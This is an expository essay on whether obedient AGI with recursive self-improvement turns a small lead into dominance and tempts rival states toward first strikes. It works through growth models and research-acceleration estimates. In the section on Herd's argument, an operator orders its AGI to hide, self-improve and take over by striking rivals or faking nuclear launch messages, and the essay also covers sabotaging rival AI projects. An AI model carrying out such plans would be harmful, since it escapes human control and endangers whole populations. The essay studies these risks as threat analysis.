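# Recursive self-improvement, compounding leads and first strikes among rivals with obedient AGI

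## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Definitions vary, but most contributors to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, mean a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level with some autonomy. An obedient AGI follows the instructions of its operator (the person, company or government in charge of it) rather than values of its own. If it can also do AI research, its operator can tell it to start recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each AI builds a better one.

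Suppose two governments, A and B, distrust each other and each has an obedient AGI, but A's is three months ahead. A three-month lead in fighter aircraft would hardly matter, but A can tell its AGI to spend those months designing a successor, which can then design another. B's advisers work out that by the time B reaches A's present position, A may have weapons or industrial power that B cannot answer. B can still hurt A today but may not be able to next year. So someone in B's government proposes bombing A's data centres now, or wrecking them with a cyberattack. A's advisers can guess that B is considering this, which gives A a reason to strike first too.

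The argument behind this case has six steps.

| | Premise | Sections with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first AGIs will follow their operators' orders. | An assumption from here on; the reasons for it are below |
| 2 | They will be able to improve themselves. | *How compute, data and training time limit self-improvement* |
| 3 | A small lead will therefore widen. | *How a head start in self-improvement can widen*; *How rivals catch up by copying, theft and trade* |
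| 4 | A wide lead gives its holder dominance. | *How fast software gains become factories, chips and output*; *Whether a lead in AI can disarm a rival* |
| 5 | Rivals will foresee this while they can still act. | *Whether states would in fact attack* |
| 6 | So striking first pays. | *Why a growing lead can give rivals a reason to strike*; *Whether states would in fact attack* |

People often treat these steps as one. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* argues that the usual case for an American race against China looks simple but rests on several premises that need separate analysis. The first is that some AI technology could give a superpower that kind of dominance.

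The steps about foresight and attack depend on what governments believe as well as on what is true. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, points out that even if an AI-enabled disarming strike were technically infeasible, fear of one could still lead a government to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise attribute the danger of an all-out race to states' expectation that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

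### From Good's intelligence explosion to Bostrom's decisive advantage

The self-improvement premise goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop this condition, which made some form of obedience part of the original argument.

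Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out Good's reasoning as explicit premises. They are that human-level AI will arrive, that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. Chalmers defines superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention as defeaters. An attack on a rival's data centres would be a form of active prevention.

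Good's argument is about machines in general and gives no reason why one project should pull away from another. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asks whether a single AI project might get to dictate the future. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, defines the two main terms. A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A singleton is a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. Bostrom treats these as separate questions because a project could have the advantage and decline to form a singleton. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to EA Forum's *Decisive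 strategic advantage*.

According to Bostrom, whether a project gets that far ahead depends on several things, including the speed of the takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it) and diffusion (the spread of a leader's advances to everyone else). In the historical technology races he looked at, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project, so the three-month lead in the case of A and B is modest.

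Bostrom gives an example of how a modest lead might still be decisive. A project needs a year to go from the human baseline to strong superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. For the first nine months, progress comes mostly from outside the system. Then the AI itself contributes most of the progress, and the rest of the path takes only three months. When the leader reaches strong superintelligence at month twelve, the follower is at month six of the same path, three months away from its own fast phase.

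We can measure the leader's advantage in two ways. The time lead is the number of months before the follower reaches the leader's present capability. The capability gap is the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's at the same moment. In Bostrom's example, the time lead stays at six months, while the capability gap becomes enormous near the end.

The relation is easy to write down when both sides move along the same curve and capability doubles at a steady rate. With a time lead of L months and a doubling time of D months, the capability gap is 2^(L/D). Here is what A's three-month lead comes to:

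| Capability doubles every | Capability gap from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 to 1 |
| 3 months | 2 to 1 |
| 1 month | 8 to 1 |

If the doubling time and the time lead stay fixed, so does the capability gap. The gap grows only if progress speeds up or the time lead gets longer, and the next section gives growth equations for working out when to expect that. "A small lead will widen" is therefore mainly a claim about the capability gap. Even if the follower steals some of the leader's methods and shortens the time lead, the gap can still grow if progress accelerates fast enough.

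Power also depends on the size of the gap. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that, with artificial superintelligence (ASI), the United States would not gain supremacy by crossing any particular capability threshold a week before China. If Chinese capabilities always stay nearly as good, China is unlikely to lose its standing as a great power.

Describing a lead in capability as a ratio assumes that capability has a single scale, but a lead in writing software need not mean an equal lead in building missiles. Chalmers makes a similar assumption about intelligence and admits that people might question it.

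### Herd's argument

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, gives the fullest statement of the argument as it applies to obedient AGI. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) asks what happens after alignment is solved, whereas much writing on the subject treats a solution as the end of the danger. Herd calls the outcome in the title "frighteningly likely" though not inevitable.

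The argument starts from the premise that the first AGIs will probably take orders. Herd writes that people who run AGI projects like power and, by definition, like their own values somewhat better than the aggregate values of humanity. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd argues that obedience is also easier to engineer, because developers don't have to specify human values precisely and stably, and can use the AGI as a collaborator in keeping it aligned as it gets smarter. Matthew Barnett commented on that essay that customers want an AI that helps them do what they want, and that few would pay for one that spends its time on whatever is best for humanity. Herd agreed.

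Herd next asks why the first operator would not prevent everyone else from developing AGI, which alignment researchers would call a pivotal act. Herd expects a fairly slow takeoff, in which an early AGI could not do something as exotic as build nanobots to melt the world's AI chips. It would have to break into rival projects' software and sabotage them, then keep up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. This could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge might lack the nerve to try it. Herd thinks governments are more likely than companies to try, and that their attempts would carry a higher risk of escalation.

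If nobody manages it, AGIs capable of self-improvement spread to more and more operators. Eventually one operator tells its AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd imagines the AGI building self-replicating factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and using them to become more intelligent and develop new weapons until it has a workable plan with a level of violence its operator accepts. Herd's list of methods includes drone and missile strikes on rival operators and their data centres, faked messages that trigger nuclear launches, altering the paths of asteroids and making the sun go nova. Whoever starts first "probably wins". Extinction or permanent dystopia could follow if vicious people order an attack while better people hope for peace.

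Herd compares this to a "non-iterated Prisoner's Dilemma" with a growing number of players. In the original, which RAND traces to its own researchers in the 1950s, the police hold two partners in crime who cannot communicate. Each can stay silent or betray the other. With the standard payoffs, each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. In Herd's version, silence means holding back and betrayal means ordering the attack. "Non-iterated" means the players meet only once. In a repeated game, a player can punish betrayal in the next round, but a successful first strike leaves nobody able to do so.

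Herd had put this more simply in the earlier exchange with Barnett, saying the game would resemble the nuclear standoff without mutually assured destruction. Nuclear states hold back partly because their rivals have a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Herd also compared the situation to chess in which a player can use a move to add new powers to their pieces, so theories of the old game are of little use in the new one. The section *Why a growing lead can give rivals a reason to strike* discusses whether the payoffs have this structure.

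As the number of operators grows, an attack becomes more likely, because any one of them can launch it. Suppose, using invented figures, that each operator independently has a 2% chance of ordering an attack in a given year. The chance of a year without an attack is then about 90% with five operators (0.98^5) and about 36% with fifty. Herd observes that the world has survived its nuclear standoff so far, "but with only nine participants to date".

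The post suggests some ways to avoid disaster. A few operators with similar values could jointly prevent further AGIs. A loose coalition could use its AGIs for universal surveillance, ideally in a way that preserves privacy. And if enough people come to expect the disaster, they may work harder to avoid it. Herd also credits Eli Tyre with a more systematic version of the argument, whose conditions come up in *Whether a lead in AI can disarm a rival*.

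One reader objected that the middle of the argument contradicts itself, because a first attack that wins must also be able to stop new AGIs from appearing, which would make a pivotal act feasible after all. Someone replied in the same discussion that an act can succeed and still be bloody and dangerous, so cautious operators put it off and the worst operator may be the one to carry it out.

Two days after posting, Herd revised the forecast in an added conclusion. Herd now thought the danger was so obvious that the first group or groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even at high risk, before fully self-improving AGI spread. Herd thought a handful of government-controlled superintelligences might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely without some new way of coordinating. Herd hoped the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI would see the problem, declare a global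 moratorium on further AGI, share the benefits widely to win over other governments, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. They would then use their obedient AGI to work out how to build one with good values of its own, and hand control to that one.

### What obedience adds

A fully obedient AGI would not turn on its makers, but it would not refuse orders either, which removes a possible safeguard. It would carry out an order to hide, expand or attack just as it would an order to cure a disease. Current models combine obedience with refusal. Herd's later *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* describes their training as a mixture of roughly four objectives: predicting text, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. Herd expects some refusal training to persist, and has become less confident that obedience will be easy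 to achieve but more confident that developers will aim for it.

A government that wants to build a secret arsenal today needs thousands of engineers, officers and officials, any of whom may refuse, leak or defect. Bostrom noted that an AI would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe, and that its perfectly loyal parts would make long-range secret projects easier. That makes a hidden build-up more plausible and a rival's denial of one harder to believe.

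On the other hand, if an AGI is obedient, humans decide whether to use the advantage it gives them. Bostrom gave several reasons why a human organisation with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it: fear of losing what it has, moral rules against certain acts, confusion about what would follow, and the cost of a takeover. For example, a state will typically not risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of expanding it tenfold. Bostrom worried that these considerations might not restrain an AI with goals of its own. They can restrain the operators of an obedient AGI, at least those who share them, though good advice from the AGI might clear up some of the confusion that now keeps people cautious.

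The rivals in the argument are therefore the operators, and their AIs do not form a separate side. Grace argues more generally that an AI could outperform the rest of humanity combined and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control its copies. A and B would still be rivals even if they ran identical copies of one obedient AGI.

Who counts as the operator may be unclear. Herd asks how an AGI would verify its operator's identity, resolve conflicting orders from a group, or decide whom to obey once its operator is dead. An AGI might also take orders from an intruder if it is as easy to jailbreak as current models, which some prompts can get to ignore their restrictions. Leaving such failures aside, the outcome depends on what the operators want and fear. One might start a war out of ambition, while another might attack only because it expects the first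 to.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

"Striking first" covers two kinds of attack that call for different remedies. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A preemptive attack aims to stop an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. If B bombs A's data centres because of how strong A will be next year, and A has no plans to attack now, B's strike is preventive. If A sees B's bombers preparing to take off for that strike and hits them on the runway, A's strike is preemptive. B has months to change its mind or make a deal, while A may have only an hour.

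Either side can have a preventive motive. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* separates attacks meant to prevent a monopoly on AGI from attacks meant to preserve one. B, the follower, would attack to prevent a monopoly because it fears that the gap will widen until A is out of reach. A, the leader, would attack to preserve one because it fears that B will catch up. The pivotal act that Herd came to expect is of this second kind.

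## How a head start in self-improvement can widen

B's motive for a preventive attack depends on A's three months turning into something much larger. Whether they do depends on how strongly an AI's present capability speeds up the making of better AI. Most models of self-improvement use some version of one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability, t is time in months, and the left-hand side is the speed at which capability rises. Because A now stands for capability, the two governments are "the leader" and "the follower" in this section. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Doubling capability multiplies the speed of progress by 2^p, which is about 1.4 if p is 1/2, 2 if p is 1, and 4 if p is 2.

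Capability, A, here means the amount of AI labour an operator gets from a fixed stock of chips. If both sides have the same number of chips, a capability gap of 4 means the leader has four AI researchers for every one of the follower's.

### Two rivals on the same curve

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). The ratio of the leader's capability A₁ to the follower's A₂ therefore grows at the rate k(A₁^(p−1) − A₂^(p−1)). If p is 1, both sides grow by the same percentage each month and the ratio stays constant. If p is above 1, the leader has the higher growth rate and the ratio rises. If p is below 1, the leader has the lower growth rate and the ratio falls.

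For a worked example, let k be 1/24 a month, let the follower's capability be 1 at month 0, and put the leader three months further along the same curve. Three values of p have simple solutions:

| p | Follower's capability at month t | Capability gap at month t |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + t/48)² | ((51 + t)/(48 + t))² |
| 1 | e^(t/24) | e^(3/24) |
| 2 | 24/(24 − t) | (24 − t)/(21 − t) |

Putting in the months gives these gaps:

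| Month | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.33 |
| 18 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 4 |

When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The follower needs 12 months for the first, 6 for the second, 3 for the third, and so on. These times add up to 24 months, so the follower's capability passes every finite level before month 24, where its curve has a vertical asymptote. The leader's asymptote comes at month 21, so the gap shoots up just before then.

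No real AI becomes infinitely capable, so the gap grows "without limit" only while the equation holds. If progress stops at a ceiling, the follower reaches it three months after the leader and the gap closes.

Even with an exponent above 1, the gap can widen slowly, depending on how far above 1 the exponent is. With p at 1.2 and everything else unchanged, the gap is 1.16 at month 20, 1.29 at month 60 and 2.25 at month 100.

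The time lead stays at three months whatever the exponent. With p at 2, for example, the leader's capability reaches 24 at month 20 and the follower's reaches 24 at month 23. To turn the gap into dominance, the leader has to use it within those three months, for instance by disarming the follower, or slow the follower down by sabotage or by cutting off its chips. Otherwise it needs more compute than the follower so that it improves faster.

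More compute raises k. A rival whose k is 20% higher moves through the same sequence of capabilities 1.2 times as fast, whatever the value of p. If the leader has this advantage, its time lead grows by a fifth of a month every month. If the follower has it, the follower catches up after 15 months. When p is 2, the leader reaches its asymptote at month 21, so the follower must be more than 14% faster to catch up before then. The example leaves out copying and theft (see *How rivals catch up by copying, theft and trade*).

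### Where the growth exponent comes from

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how recent work gets a growth exponent out of a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's economic work, A is the stock of technology, and here it is the efficiency of AI software. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The other two symbols represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

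The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for what economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. When twice as many researchers work at once, they duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating, so they produce less than twice as much. If λ is 0.5, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 41%.

The exponent β, which is above 0, represents how ideas get harder to find, known as the fishing-out effect. If β were 0, a fixed workforce would improve the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that workforce adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

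With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth therefore slows down. But if AI does the research, the workforce grows with the technology. The amount of AI labour is the compute available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, this is the equation from the start of the section, with p = 1 + λ − β. The 1 is there because researchers build on what they already have, and without either kind of diminishing returns they would improve it by a steady percentage. The λ is added because the workforce grows as the software improves, and β is subtracted because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give p = 1.2, and swapping them gives p = 0.8.

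Since λ is at most 1 and β is above 0, the growth exponent in this equation is always below 2. The p = 2 column in the worked example is therefore the limiting case, in which researchers never get in each other's way and ideas never get harder to find. A measures only efficiency, though. An AI could also make its successors more intelligent, so Ord describes the efficiency model as something of a lower bound.

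In this section, p is the growth exponent and r is λ/β. This use of r follows Forethought, a research organisation that has published much of the work on this question. Ord uses r for the growth exponent instead. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but they differ everywhere else. If λ is 1, an r of 2 corresponds to a p of 1.5, and an r of 0.5 corresponds to a p of 0. One of the Forethought papers below uses p for something else, which is λ scaled down to allow for research needing experiments as well as labour.

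### Estimates of whether progress would accelerate

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. They start with a toy model in which one AGI writes one research paper a month and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AGIs.

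Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. The number of papers needed grows faster than the number of AGIs, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle. Now suppose each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs three papers, which two AGIs write in 1.5 months, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In the model, growth reaches a vertical asymptote after eight months. The tipping point between slowing down and speeding up is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

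The ratio r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. Human researchers face the same diminishing returns, so Eth and Davidson could estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. They used estimates by the research group Epoch AI for five fields. The last column below converts each to a growth exponent, assuming λ is 1.

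| Field | Epoch AI's central estimate of r | Growth exponent p if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 1.71 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, where the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The number of researchers in a field is a crude measure of effort because it leaves out how good they are. The image-recognition figures also cover the compute needed to train a system, while the toy model covers the compute needed to run one.

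They then adjust the estimates. Combining better training algorithms with other gains, such as better prompting or running a model faster, could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency figures don't capture could raise it by about as much again. That brings their best guess to between 1 and 4.

But researchers made all this progress while their computing power for experiments was growing, and that growth may explain part of it. Adjusting for a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson cut the range to between 0.5 and 2. If λ is 1, that corresponds to a growth exponent between 0 and 1.5. A head start soon becomes unimportant at the low end and widens quickly at the high end. They call acceleration "at least decently likely", which seems about as strong a claim as the data can support.

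Their numbers also show that a gap can open up even if progress fizzles. They put the present doubling time of AI software at about six months and suppose, for illustration, that it drops to one month when AI takes over all the research. Now apply this to two rivals three months apart, with r at 0.7, so that each doubling takes 35% longer than the last:

| Moment | Capability gap |
|---|---|
| The leader fully automates its research | 1.4 |
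| The follower does the same, three months later | 5.3 |
| Nine months after that | 1.7 |

The gap almost quadruples because the leader spends three months at the new speed while the follower is still at the old one. It then shrinks, as the theory predicts for an exponent below 1. In practice, automation would probably come gradually and spread out the jump. Still, an exponent below 1 doesn't make the follower safe, because the leader's advantage could be largest in the first few months.

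If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before. The leader's software improves 32-fold in the first 73 days, and the follower doesn't finish automating its own research until more than two weeks after that. A follower that waits for proof of an explosion before acting might have no time left.

Ord points out that if self-improvement made progress ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, a year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace. A three-month lead would then equal thirty months at the human pace.

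### How large an explosion might be

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to estimate how much progress the loop would produce before it runs out. They start from an AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They hold compute fixed and simulate what follows. They measure the results in years of AI progress at the recent rate, counting gains from both chips and software.

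| Total progress | Chance of it happening within a year | Chance of it happening within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software. Matching three years of total progress through software alone would therefore require six years' worth of software progress.

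The gap between two rivals can be measured in effective compute, the computing power used to develop AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a three-month lead gives the leader 1.8 times the follower's effective compute. If three years of progress take one year, the same lead gives it 5.6 times as much on average over that year. If ten years of progress take one year, the ratio is about 300. If ten years of progress take four months, which has roughly a one-in-ten chance, the leader would finish its intelligence explosion when the follower was one month into its own.

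Effective compute is abstract, so Davidson and Houlden use guesses by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to translate it into a workforce. A million-fold increase, or six years of progress, might take a company from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts to 30 million superintelligent ones that each think four times as fast.

The forecast rests on three inputs, and they guessed each of them as a range:

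| Input | Range | Median | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up when AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times | 8 | Surveys of AI researchers, a list of things the AI could do, a simple economic formula |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Past growth in research effort and efficiency, adjusted for fixed compute and smarter AI |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | – | The efficiency of human learning, plus guesses about how far AI could surpass it |

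The simulation draws values at random from each range and runs the model many times. It uses log-uniform distributions, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 4 and 8. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate after the initial jump, which requires r to be above 1. A log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6 gives a 58% chance of a value above 1 simply because of where the range begins and ends. If they had set the lower end at 0.2, the chance would have been 44%. The historical data don't show which lower end is right.

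Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in its specific numbers. They describe the room for improvement as the most uncertain input. Holding compute fixed makes their forecast conservative, since a real company would keep buying chips, but they also assume that nobody pauses for safety or legal review, which makes it aggressive.

Some other forecasts are more conservative, and others less so. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-driven explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, depicts a faster explosion, and Davidson and Houlden give roughly a 20% chance of one faster than *AI 2027*'s median forecast. Bostrom thought a transition of days or weeks was plausible.

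### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

Ord's paper shows that the gap can widen without a vertical asymptote, so finding asymptotes absurd is not a reason to dismiss the widening gap. The two can seem inseparable because, with a power law such as kA^p, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote.

Ord replaces kA^p with a general function f(A). Growth eventually outpaces every exponential if f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, rises without limit. There is an asymptote only if the integral of 1/f(A), which is the time capability takes to climb from its starting level to infinity, is finite. The function A log A meets the first condition but not the second. Capability then grows as an exponential of an exponential but remains finite at every date.

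Ord suggests that this function might arise if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers, A, grows. If each one's productivity is proportional to log A, their combined speed is proportional to A log A.

The two-rival argument applies directly, because the gap widens whenever the percentage growth rate rises with capability. The first three columns of the table below follow Ord's classification, and the last shows the result for rivals a fixed time apart.

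| Speed of progress proportional to | Capability over time | Vertical asymptote? | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No | Shrinks towards 1 |
| A | Exponential | No | Constant |
| A log A | Exponential of an exponential | No | Grows without limit |
| A(log A)² | e^(1/(t*−t)) | Yes, at t* | Grows without limit |
| A² | 1/(t*−t) | Yes, at t* | Grows without limit |

One of Ord's examples shows how large the gap can get even without a vertical asymptote. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. Capability then follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date, though many people would take the pattern for a run-up to infinity. A developer with a three-month lead would be 1.6 times as capable as its rival at the start and 57 times as capable a year later.

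Ord thinks this kind of growth is more likely than growth with an asymptote, mainly because each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time, as the next section discusses. But the follower's position is little better under this kind of growth.

Another of Ord's points is a bigger problem for the claim that a small lead widens. Intelligence has no agreed scale, and the shape of a progress curve depends on the scale used. Ord gives the example of chess, where computers' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is the logarithm of a measure based on the odds of winning, and progress on that measure has been exponential.

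The capability gap depends on the scale in the same way. In the worked example with p at 1, the gap stays at 1.13 forever. If we measure the logarithm of capability instead, the gap between the same two rivals falls from 1.25 at month 12 to 1.03 at month 120. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether there is an asymptote, because if a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too. It doesn't affect the time lead either.

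A claim that the gap will widen is useful only if it defines how the gap is measured. AI labour per chip is a reasonable measure, because an operator can put that labour to work.

### How much of AI research AI already does

The derivation of p assumed that AI does all the research. People still do part of it, and while they do, better AI speeds up only some of the work, which weakens the feedback. When a three-month lead begins to widen, if it ever does, therefore depends partly on how close AI is to doing all the research.

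The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages from July. One instance of Claude investigated how staff and AI had done each kind of task, and another rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

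By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

The share of work AI does differs from how much it speeds the work up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. At 90%, the speed-up could be at most tenfold. The actual speed-up also depends on how much Claude helps with the tasks it doesn't lead. Claude also produces the ratings, so if it overrates or underrates its own contribution, the index would be skewed too.

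Figures for code can be even more misleading. Anthropic puts Claude's share of its code at 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. A commenter on its blog objected to measuring AI's share of work at all, because having AIs changes which work a company takes on.

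Counting code also leaves out the choice of what to try next, which is a large part of research. Anthropic tested Claude on this by comparing its choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

Faster work doesn't speed up progress by the same factor either, because experiments still take time and chips. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace. Anthropic's own estimate was roughly forty times as fast, compared with the fourfold gain it had observed at the time. If Anthropic is right, even large productivity gains could barely change the pace of progress.

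It is therefore better to measure the pace itself. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

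Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

At twice the old pace, a three-month lead covers as much progress as six months did before. But the faster pace doesn't show that the growth exponent is above 1, because a new training method can speed everyone up once without starting a self-improvement loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier near-doubling to April 2024, around the time when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

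Estimating p requires knowing how the pace of progress changes as capability rises. Suppose effective compute rose tenfold while its percentage growth rate doubled, and nothing else changed. Then p would be about 1.3, since 10^0.3 is about 2. But companies also add chips and staff, which cause part of the speed-up. Ord adds that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because the relation between capability and progress may change at higher levels of capability.

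Outsiders have even less evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. In its public risk report in August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A rival government would not have the private version to help it judge whether it was about to fall behind, unless it had stolen a copy.

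## How compute, data and training time limit self-improvement

A researcher who thinks of a better way to train an AI has to try it out, and that takes chips and time. If an operator's AGI supplies a hundred times as many researchers while the stock of chips stays the same, each can run only a hundredth as many experiments. These AI researchers also run on chips, so the operator has to divide its stock between running them and running their experiments.

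Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour was needed to double Anthropic's pace of progress. Capability grows through larger training runs as well as better software. If only software progress has sped up, it must be two to three times as fast as before for the total to double. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so labour must rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that about ten times as much labour is needed today. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

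### The ceiling that fixed compute puts on research

Economists often describe two inputs that depend on each other with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. For AI research it gives the pace of software progress, Y, as

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, human or AI. The weight α sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb–Douglas, and more labour always helps, but by less and less. Below 0, a shortage of one input limits progress no matter how much of the other is available.

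Let today's compute, labour and pace all equal 1, give the inputs equal weight, and hold compute fixed. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace can never exceed

(1/2)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 2^5, or 32 times today's pace. At ρ = −0.5 it is only 2^2, or 4 times. This is how the pace rises on the way there:

| Labour multiplied by | Pace at ρ = 0 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = −0.5 |
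|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 4.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 32 | 4 |

The first row matters most for interpreting today's evidence. If Cotra is right that labour has risen about tenfold, the three cases still look much alike, and METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up vary far too widely (from 1.1 to 2.9) to tell them apart.

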